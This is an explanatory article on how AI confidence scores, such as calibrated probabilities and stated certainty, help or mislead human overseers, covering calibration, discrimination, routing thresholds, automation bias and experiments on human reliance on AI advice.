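# How AI Confidence Scores Guide, Help and Mislead Human Oversight

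## What a confidence score is and what the overseer does with it

A confidence score is a number, label or phrase that an AI system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. A program that identifies animals in photographs may output "fox, 92%", and a chatbot may write that it is "fairly sure" of a date. People who oversee such systems, such as radiologists or content moderators, use the scores to decide which answers to accept, check or overrule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out that a system's overall accuracy does not show how reliable any single prediction is. A score for each answer might provide that information, depending on how the system produces it and how the person uses it.

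### Where scores come from

Many AI systems are classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A typical classifier computes a probability for every category, and the probability of the category it chooses serves as its confidence score. Developers can also run several versions of a model on the same input and treat closer agreement among the results as higher confidence.

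Large language models have no fixed set of categories, because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), which compares 27 ways of estimating their confidence in medical consultations, sorts the methods into three families:

- Token-level methods use the probability that the model computes for each token of its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, usually with a correction for length, since long answers would otherwise always score low.
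- Consistency methods put the same question to the model repeatedly. If nine of ten samples give the same answer, the score might be 90%.
- Self-stated methods ask the model for a figure, and it writes something like "I am 80% sure".

These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this change alone changed whether token scores or stated scores were closer to actual accuracy.

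Models also tend to repeat a few figures when they state their confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), five values made up 92% of the confidence figures stated by the open model Qwen3-32B. An overseer who wants to check the least certain tenth of the answers may then find that half of them are tied. Repeated sampling is an alternative, but it cost roughly four to seven times as much in the same comparison. In ordinary use, people rarely have this choice because they see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, conclude that users depend on stated confidence and on cues such as hedging or a refusal to answer.

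### Confidence scores and risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely an outcome is, such as cancer or reoffending. Risk scores and confidence scores are easy to confuse because both appear as percentages. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) includes an example of each. In one, a clinic schedules a follow-up whenever the predicted probability of relapse, a risk score, exceeds 0.7. In the other, a user asks a language model for the probability that its answer is correct, which is a confidence score.

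Suppose a system rates three patients' risk of relapse at 2%, 50% and 98%, and predicts "relapse" for anyone above 50%. If the ratings are accurate, its prediction of "no relapse" for the first patient is as likely to be correct as its prediction of "relapse" for the third. Its prediction for the second patient is the least certain, but an overseer who checks patients from highest risk to lowest will reach that patient only halfway through the list.

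### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a system that gives 100 answers, gets 70 of them right and attaches "70%" to every one is perfectly calibrated. But nobody can use its scores to identify the 30 wrong answers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists such constant confidence among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

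The constant score lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (Some papers call this metacognitive sensitivity.) Another system might also get 70 of 100 answers right, but give 90% confidence to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. This system is perfectly calibrated too. But a person with time to check only fifty answers can check the group marked 50% and find 25 of the 30 errors. With the constant score, they would find 15 on average.

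The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Both imaginary systems have an error of zero. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the two-level score has an AUROC of about 0.74.

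If the two groups are relabelled as 99% and 80%, the order of the answers does not change, so AUROC stays at 0.74. But the system is now overconfident, because half of the answers marked 80% are wrong. Developers can often correct overconfidence afterwards by mapping the raw scores onto observed accuracy. Poor discrimination is harder to fix and, according to Li and Steyvers, typically requires changing the model's design or training.

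Published figures do not always help an overseer judge either property. In medicine, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of risk models came with a figure for discrimination and only 36% with one for calibration. Discrimination here means how well a risk score separates patients who go on to have the disease from those who do not. Li and Steyvers warn that this differs from how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, even though both measures are called AUC. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families.

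### Display and routing

An organisation can display the score beside the answer and let a person decide, or it can use the score for routing, so that answers above a threshold take effect automatically and answers below it go to a person. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe routing inside software agents, where confidence determines whether the system takes an action, asks the user or stops.

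With the two-level score from the example and a threshold of 70%, the machine accepts the fifty answers marked 90% without human review, including five that are wrong. The reviewer receives the other fifty, half of which are wrong. If the organisation displays the scores instead, the reviewer must read all hundred answers and may catch the five confident errors, but may also overrule correct answers.

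Displaying a score also requires better calibration than routing by it. Routing can work with poorly calibrated scores if somebody sets the threshold from observed error rates, because only the order of the cases matters. The version marked 99% and 80%, for example, sorts the answers just as well if the threshold is 90%. But a person who reads "80%" is likely to take it as the chance that the answer is correct, and a poorly calibrated score would badly mislead them.

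### Right or wrong advice, accepted or rejected

When a person sees a system's advice while making a decision, there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI advice was right 75% of the time, and the participants saw no confidence score.

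| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance: 54.2% of decisions | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Correct rejection: 9.7% |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do with advice, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

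The participants in the car experiment made the right decision 63.9% of the time and would have done better by accepting all the advice. They accepted about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. A discriminating confidence score is supposed to make right and wrong advice easier to distinguish. The hoped-for result is complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either does alone. But Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

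Some experimenters ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. In this design, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes, over-reliance has the narrower meaning of abandoning a correct initial answer for wrong advice. It does not include cases where someone was wrong from the start and accepted wrong advice. Rates of over-reliance from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

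Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one possible cause of over-reliance. A person can also accept wrong advice without this bias. If a system is right nine times in ten and nothing in the case points the other way, accepting its advice is reasonable, even though the advice will be wrong one time in ten.

To isolate automation bias, researchers need a task in which the contrary evidence is plainly available. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce six events, these students missed 2.44 of them on average, while the students without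 it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these omission errors. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, which she calls commission errors. The group with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 against 84, so an aid can be worth having even if it produces automation bias.

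### Cockpits, control rooms and alarms

Questions about reliance on machines came up in aviation and heavy industry well before current AI systems. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, collected accidents in which pilots had become monitors of automatic equipment. One captain continued a landing approach through three alerts from the ground proximity warning system, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. Another crew, at Denver, abandoned a take-off because of a false stall warning, although airspeed and pitch were normal, and overran the runway. Wiener and Curry add that this crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as genuine.

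*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of this problem, and it deals mainly with the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is chiefly to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill and working knowledge both fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when the situation is most unusual. Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She added that the most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may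 need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her argument applies to both uses of a confidence score. Routing removes the easy cases, so reviewers lose the practice those cases gave them. When the score is displayed instead, people have to judge a system that may outperform them. Experience does not reliably solve these problems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that experts as well as novices had lapses in monitoring, and that simple practice did not overcome them.

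Research on alarms led to something close to a displayed confidence score. Designers often set an alarm's threshold low so that it misses nothing, which causes many false alarms. Operators then respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that signal several levels of likelihood instead. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared the two designs with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. A simple alarm went off 68 times and was right 43% of the time, and participants responded to 38 of the alarms. In a graded version, red alarms were right 88% of the time and yellow warnings 29%. Participants responded to all 16 red alarms and to 12 of the 52 yellow warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions overall. This was entirely because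 they intervened unnecessarily less often; they did not miss fewer real faults. Participants had no information besides the alarm, so the experiment does not show how people weigh a graded signal against evidence of their own.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models show how much a score could contribute if the person used it perfectly. Li and Steyvers assume a decision-maker who judges their own accuracy correctly and knows how the machine's confidence relates to its accuracy. They describe the result as an upper bound. Laboratory experiments test what people do with the score. Because the researchers control the advice and assign participants at random, they can attribute a difference in decisions to the score. However, of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI.

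Trials with professionals test real expertise, but usually without the workload and consequences of an ordinary working day. Records of systems in use include both, but it is hard to establish causes from them. Wiener and Curry, for example, could not tell from brief incident reports how much faulty hardware, improper set-up and the crew's mistaken expectations were each to blame. Researchers also attack models, changing an input or the model itself to shift its confidence. A successful attack proves that a score can fail in that way, but not how often it does so in practice.

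## When a score can improve a joint decision in theory

Checking a machine's least certain answers finds many of its errors, but this helps only if the person does better on those cases than the machine did. Because overseers also make mistakes, sometimes more than the machine, researchers have built mathematical models of joint decisions to work out how much a confidence score can add. Some of these models show that even a perfectly calibrated score may not be enough for a good joint decision.

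### The switch point

Li and Steyvers model a person who answers a question, sees the machine's answer and confidence score, and then chooses between the two answers. The person has the same probability $c_h$ of being right on every case, and knows both this probability and how often the machine is right at each confidence score.

Since the machine's chance of being right rises with its score, there is one score at which that chance equals the person's own. The person should keep their own answer below this switch point and take the machine's above it. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time should follow the machine whenever its score corresponds to a better than 70% chance. An overconfident machine might display "85%" at the switch point, but this does no harm in the model because the person knows that a displayed 85% means a 70% chance. Joint accuracy therefore depends on the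 score's discrimination, not its calibration.

To calculate it, Li and Steyvers use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. They convert the machine's scores to log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and assume that these follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the separation $d$. At $d=0$ the score has no discrimination, and $d=1$ corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. Joint accuracy is then

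$$A = c_h\bigl[\theta_m\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta_m)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta_m\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c_h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta_m)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the machine's accuracy and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the machine's right answers that score below the switch point, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the same share for its wrong answers. The first part of the formula covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the last part counts the right answers they accept from the machine.

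Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time can choose between two machines. The first is also right 70% of the time and has a separation of 1. The person follows it in 58% of cases, where it is right 84% of the time, and keeps their own answer in the rest. Joint accuracy is about 78.0%. The second machine is right 75% of the time but has a separation of only 0.5. The person follows it in 73% of cases, where it is right 79% of the time, and joint accuracy is about 76.9%. The less accurate machine helps more, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion.

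An inversion requires a person whose judgment can improve on the machine's accuracy. Someone who is right only 10% of the time should almost always follow either machine, and would then be right 70% of the time with the first and 75% with the second. Li and Steyvers also find inversions in a version of the model where the person's confidence varies from case to case.

The formula also assumes that the person's accuracy doesn't depend on the machine's score. This is doubtful for cases like a blurred X-ray, which is hard for both the person and the machine. Suppose the person in the example is right only 60% of the time below the switch point and 77% above it, so that their overall accuracy is still 70%. If they keep the same switch point, joint accuracy with the first machine drops from 78.0% to 73.8%, which removes more than half of the gain.

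### A test with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers tested the model on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of dots in four colours, chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own before learning the correct answer. Each participant worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and discrimination the researchers had set.

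| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column shows the final accuracy the formula predicts from each group's accuracy before advice. With the assistant's accuracy held at 66%, better discrimination raised final accuracy by 11 percentage points. The inversion also appeared, with the assistant that was right only 55% of the time helping people more than the three 66% assistants with lower discrimination. Every group's final accuracy was within about four points of the prediction. The group whose assistant had no discrimination slightly exceeded it, which is possible because people can keep their own answer when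 they are sure.

These conditions were favourable, because participants had a hundred rounds of immediate feedback in which to learn what the scores meant, and an AUROC of 0.99 is close to perfect. Developers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older open language models on a reading comprehension benchmark and found that the more accurate models mostly had better discrimination too, with a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC.

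### When person and machine make the same mistakes

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, not independent, on benchmarks of real-world forecasting and social science. When people's estimates were too high, the models' estimates tended to be too high as well. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

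Byun and Wilder also work out what this means for someone who does not know how good the machine is. Their model deals with numerical predictions and has no separate confidence score. The person knows only that the machine's predictions have a covariance of at least $\delta$ with the truth. If the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can always find a rule that is guaranteed to beat their own predictions: they give a small weight to the part of the machine's prediction that they could not have foreseen from their own. If the errors may be positively correlated, with a covariance of up to $\gamma$, such a guarantee exists only when

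$$\gamma < \delta\,\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the share of the variance in the person's predictions that is noise. The better the person is, the smaller $\nu$ becomes and the less shared error the rule can tolerate. Someone who knew exactly how both sets of predictions relate to the truth would not have this problem, and could gain from any machine that told them something new.

A score based on information the person already has can also make a decision worse. Suppose a doctor gives a disease a 50% chance before seeing any evidence. A blood test then favours the disease by three to one, and an examination counts against it by four to one. Together these give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of disease, so the doctor would lean against it. A machine given only the blood test reports 75%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, they count the test twice, arrive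 at 69%, and make a worse decision than they would have made without the machine.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effect at different degrees of overlap between what the person and the machine know. With little overlap, even people who make this mistake benefit from the machine's advice. With moderate overlap, a weak machine's advice does harm and is best withheld until the machine improves. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always for the person or the machine to decide alone. In all three cases, if the machine keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, letting the machine decide alone eventually works best.

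Calibration does not protect against these problems. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers a person and a machine who both give perfectly calibrated probabilities, and any fixed rule for turning the two numbers into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. The paper proves that unless the rule practically always follows the same party, in some situations it does worse than the less accurate of the two. This is because calibration holds only on average, so answers given with 95% confidence may be right much less often when the other party disagrees.

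The theorem has one exception. It is safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain, so one party could make the decisions and the other could override them only when completely certain they are wrong. Routing decisions by a very high confidence threshold, such as 99%, has no such guarantee, because a party who is 99% confident can still be wrong.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make successful combination possible: independence between the person and the machine, which nobody can ensure, and data on how their predictions relate to each other and to the true answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used a model of this kind to study what determines how well such combinations perform, accounting for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human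 and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts a Bayesian framework that estimates the correlation between the two parties from past cases. In both papers a statistical procedure combines the judgments, whereas an overseer who sees only a score on a screen has to combine them in their head.

### Why perfect calibration can fall short

Someone combining the numbers in their head will probably treat a higher score as a stronger reason to go along with it. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that this approach can rule out the best decisions even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

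In their setting, a person makes a yes-or-no decision. The person has some confidence that the answer is "yes" and also sees the machine's probability of "yes". A machine score of 0.4 therefore means "no" with 60% confidence. The following example has two machine scores and two levels of human confidence.

| Machine's score for "yes" | Person's confidence in "yes" | Share of cases | Actual chance of "yes" | Best answer |
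|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 25% | 0.2 | No |
| 0.4 | High | 25% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.6 | Low | 37.5% | 0.667 | Yes |
| 0.6 | High | 12.5% | 0.4 | No |

The machine is perfectly calibrated. Of the cases it scores at 0.4, half have a 20% chance of "yes" and half have a 60% chance, which averages 40%. The cases it scores at 0.6 have an average chance of 60%. The person's confidence is also slightly informative. The answer is "yes" in 48% of cases where their confidence is low and 53% where it is high.

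Choosing the best answer in every row is right 67.5% of the time. But when the person's confidence is high, this means answering "yes" at a score of 0.4 and "no" at 0.6, which hardly anyone would do without long records showing that it works. Among policies that never switch from "yes" to "no" as the score rises, the best is to answer "yes" in every row except the first. It is right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the machine alone and 52.5% for the person alone. The pair therefore achieves complementarity but is 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the same two numbers would allow.

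Calibration makes a score of 0.6 correct on average across all the cases that receive it, but the score can still be too low for cases where the person has low confidence and too high for those where they have high confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even if the machine gives the true probability given all its data. A doctor can see things that are missing from that data, such as how ill a patient looks, so what the score implies about a patient depends on what the doctor has seen.

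A reversal is harmful only if it crosses the point at which the best decision changes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, that point is a 50% chance of "yes". If missing a disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the point is 10%. In the example, the actual chance falls from 60% to 40% as the score rises, which crosses 50%. A fall from 90% to 70% would have been harmless, because the best answer would be "yes" both times.

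The theorem shows that infinitely many such situations exist, but not how common they are in practice or how large the loss usually is.

### Matching the score to the person

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is to require a match between the machine's score and human confidence, a property they call human-alignment. A higher machine score must always mean a likelier outcome, whatever the person's own confidence, and higher human confidence must never mean a less likely one. Formally, for any two pairs of human confidence $h$ and machine score $b$ with $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

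$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b')$$

When this holds everywhere, some policy that respects the order of the scores is the best policy overall. When it holds approximately, the loss from using such a policy is at most proportional to the size of the violations. The largest violation in the example is between the last two rows of the table, where the chance of "yes" drops by 0.267 even though the machine's score is the same and the person is more confident.

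Developers can achieve a match through multicalibration, which computer scientists first developed to make predictions fair to different groups. It calibrates a score separately within each group, which here means within each level of human confidence. In the example, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 would become 0.2 and 0.667 in the low-confidence cases, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the high-confidence cases. A person who then answers "yes" whenever the new score is above 0.5 is right 67.5% of the time.

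This has practical drawbacks. The system must ask for the person's confidence before showing its score, and it may show two people different scores for the same case. Someone also has to collect past cases that record the person's confidence, the machine's score and the true answer. In the simpler of the two procedures that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe, developers take all past cases at one level of human confidence and sort them by machine score into bins of equal size. For a new case, the system displays the share of past cases in the matching bin whose true answer was "yes". Each level of confidence therefore needs enough past cases to fill its own bins.

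Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 judgments that 471 Americans had made in an earlier experiment. The tasks were to date a painting, recognise a city, detect sarcasm, and guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. At every level of initial confidence, participants raised their confidence more when the machine's score was higher, as the theorem assumes. The match was nearly perfect for cities and worst for census data. With the machine's help, people did better than on their own in all four tasks, but they beat the machine only on cities. That fits the theory, although the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution about the conclusion.

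### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) deliberately varied the match in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, in which 703 people played an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the machine's probability of red and could change their guess. Each point earned a bonus of 12 pence.

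The first three groups had the same calibrated machine scores. Each score was given to two kinds of pile, one redder than the score indicated and one less red. The researchers varied the match by changing which cards players saw. In one group, the visible cards were biased towards the machine's score, so the redder piles looked less red than they were and the others looked redder. Among piles with the same score, players therefore tended to be more confident of red when the pile was actually less red. The largest violation of the match was 0.20 in this group, 0.06 in a group that saw an unbiased selection, and 0.10 in a group where the bias went the other way.

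The researchers then counted how often players' final guess was the majority colour of the pile, which is the best possible guess. When the first guess was poor, players in the two better-matched groups corrected it more often than those in the poorly matched group, by at least 15 percentage points. When the first guess was the best one, these two groups did slightly worse than the poorly matched group, by 1 and 2 percentage points.

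A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the poorly matched group, but with scores reprocessed by multicalibration, using data from 302 of the 703 participants. Reprocessing reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended on the best guess only 0.02 more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been good but weak when it had been poor.

The small gain is the better guide to what a developer could achieve, because only the scores differed in that comparison. In the others, the players had also seen different cards. The theorem does not seem to explain the gain of 0.15 either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the best accuracy players could have reached if they never trusted a higher score less than a lower one, and it was almost the same in every group. Shared mistakes are a more likely explanation. Biasing the cards towards the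 machine's score made players agree with the machine more often, including when both were wrong, and in those cases the score could not correct the player's guess. Consistent with this, players in the better-matched groups disagreed with the machine more often.

### How quickly people could learn

People can benefit from a good policy only if they can find it. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how a match affects how quickly people learn from experience. They measured this by regret, the total amount lost over $T$ decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

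Without a match, the meaning of each machine score can differ at every level of human confidence, so the learner has to work out each combination separately. With four levels of confidence and ten scores, that is 40 separate lessons. With a match, the learner needs only one threshold for each level of confidence, above which they answer "yes". That makes four. In the general case, no method of learning can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

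$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot|B|\cdot T}$$

where $|H|$ is the number of levels of human confidence and $|B|$ the number of machine scores. Under a perfect match, a simple method keeps regret to the order of

$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot T\log T}$$

The number of machine scores no longer appears in the expression, so a finely graded score does not take longer to learn. These expressions describe how regret grows over a long run of decisions, but they do not give the number of cases a hospital's doctors would need.

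Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that relied on a match learned the best policy with less regret than one that did not, even though no match was perfect. The exception was the census task, where the chance of "yes" often did not rise with the machine's score. These learners were algorithms, so it remains open whether people would benefit in the same way. The result also requires the learner to find out the right answer after every decision, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it.

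### What the models leave out

All these models measure how often decisions are right, but not the time or effort they take. In the example with two machines, the person relies on their own judgment in about 423 of every 1,000 cases with the more discriminating machine, and in about 269 with the more accurate one. The more discriminating machine yields 11 more right answers but may require the person to work through 154 more cases, so a busy reviewer could reasonably prefer the other. Li and Steyvers suggest extending the model to include the time and computation required. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, researchers have studied time pressure and the effort of engaging with an AI system as conditions under which people rely on it too much or too little.

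This account also leaves out blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) points out that a bad outcome may attract more scrutiny when the decision went against a recommendation. Penalties also vary with the type of error. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have trouble with an insurer, but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. Blame can shift the switch point a long way. A person who is right 70% of the time should normally keep their own answer whenever the machine's chance of being right is below 70%. But if the penalty for an error is twice as large when they went against the machine's advice as when they followed it, they minimize their expected penalty by following any advice with a better than 40% chance of being right. They may therefore over-rely on the machine even if they understand the score perfectly.

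Finally, the models assume that people handle probabilities well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume less than Li and Steyvers do, only that people respond to a higher score in the right direction, and on average the card players did. But the players' first guesses were right about 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the group, while the best guess from the same visible cards would have been right 69% to 74% of the time. They made these errors before they saw any machine score, in a game that only required estimating a proportion. If people also react too weakly to a score, a deliberately exaggerated one might lead to better decisions, which none of these models accounts for.

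## Laboratory experiments on showing people a confidence score

The mathematical models assume that people rely more on a system when its confidence score is higher. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption, and whether responding to the score improves people's decisions. The experiments in this section used confidence estimates from real AI models, some of which were poor, while some researchers have deliberately distorted the scores in other experiments. People often relied more on the system when its score was high, but their accuracy rose in only some of the experiments, and rarely by much.

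### An early test with income predictions

In some earlier experiments the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that led them to follow it more often improved their results. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) gives the example of a deception-detection test in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Participants became more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, and still did better overall. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) raises a similar objection. An experiment is more informative when people and AI are about equally accurate, because people then have to work out which advice to accept.

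Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with 72 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each case, participants read eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Beside each fact they saw how many people in ten with the same characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases they worked through 40 more, giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the AI's.

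Half of the participants saw a confidence score, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that everyone saw many uncertain cases. As a stricter test of trust, half of the participants also had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

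Showing participants the AI's confidence score changed how often they chose its answer over their own. Those who did not see the score did so about equally often at every level of AI confidence. Those who saw it did so much more often when the score was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared among people who could not see the AI's answer.

But participants who saw the score were not significantly more accurate than those who did not. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues think the score didn't help because people did badly on the same cases as the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra reliance changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their own answers were no better. Participants were less accurate than the AI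 at every level of confidence, so there was no switch point of the kind Li and Steyvers's model describes, and the average participant would have done best to accept every answer, whatever the score.

The researchers had tried to give half the participants an advantage over the AI by training it without marital status and pointing out to these participants that they had this extra fact. This made no significant difference to how much people relied on the AI. However, leaving out marital status had lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so knowing it gave participants little advantage.

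### Confidence against a record of accuracy

People who work with a system also learn how often it is right. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied how people weigh that record against a confidence score. Their 1,224 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Everyone saw the AI's answer and a score, but some people saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and others only scores between 80% and 100%.

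The researchers also varied two accuracy figures. At the start, they told participants that the AI had been right 60% or 90% of the time in earlier tests. Halfway through, participants learned that it had been right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases.

Higher scores made people think the AI's answers were more likely to be right. Among those working with the less accurate AI, the difference was 7.2 percentage points before a halfway report told them how accurate the AI had been. But higher scores did not reliably make people change their answers to match the AI's. In the second half, the accuracy given in the halfway report had the largest effect on whether people changed their answers to match, at 0.75 standard deviations. The accuracy announced at the start had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, and the confidence score had no detectable effect.

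Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suspect that participants partly copied the displayed score when asked how likely the AI was to be right, since both numbers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

This seems to contradict the income experiment, where higher scores made people follow the AI more. Knowledge of the AI's record cannot fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' participants also learned how accurate it had been in practice. It may matter more that they saw the score vary from case to case and learned the right answer each time, whereas Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw scores in one narrow range and got no feedback on individual cases. Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment therefore shows that people do not necessarily follow a system with higher confidence scores more than one with lower scores.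 It is weaker evidence on whether people can use scores to tell a single system's good answers from its bad ones, which is what an overseer has to do.

The results are still concerning. If a good record leads people to ignore the score, they lose their only information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) directly compared several kinds of information in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases (80%). Participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

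| What participants saw | Accuracy of their decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and a confidence score for each case | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall 80% figure and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

The researchers produced the figure for similar cases with a decision tree, a program that sorts cases using a series of simple questions. They trained it to predict where the AI would go wrong, and it divided people into groups with similar characteristics. Participants then saw how often the AI had been right about the current person's group.

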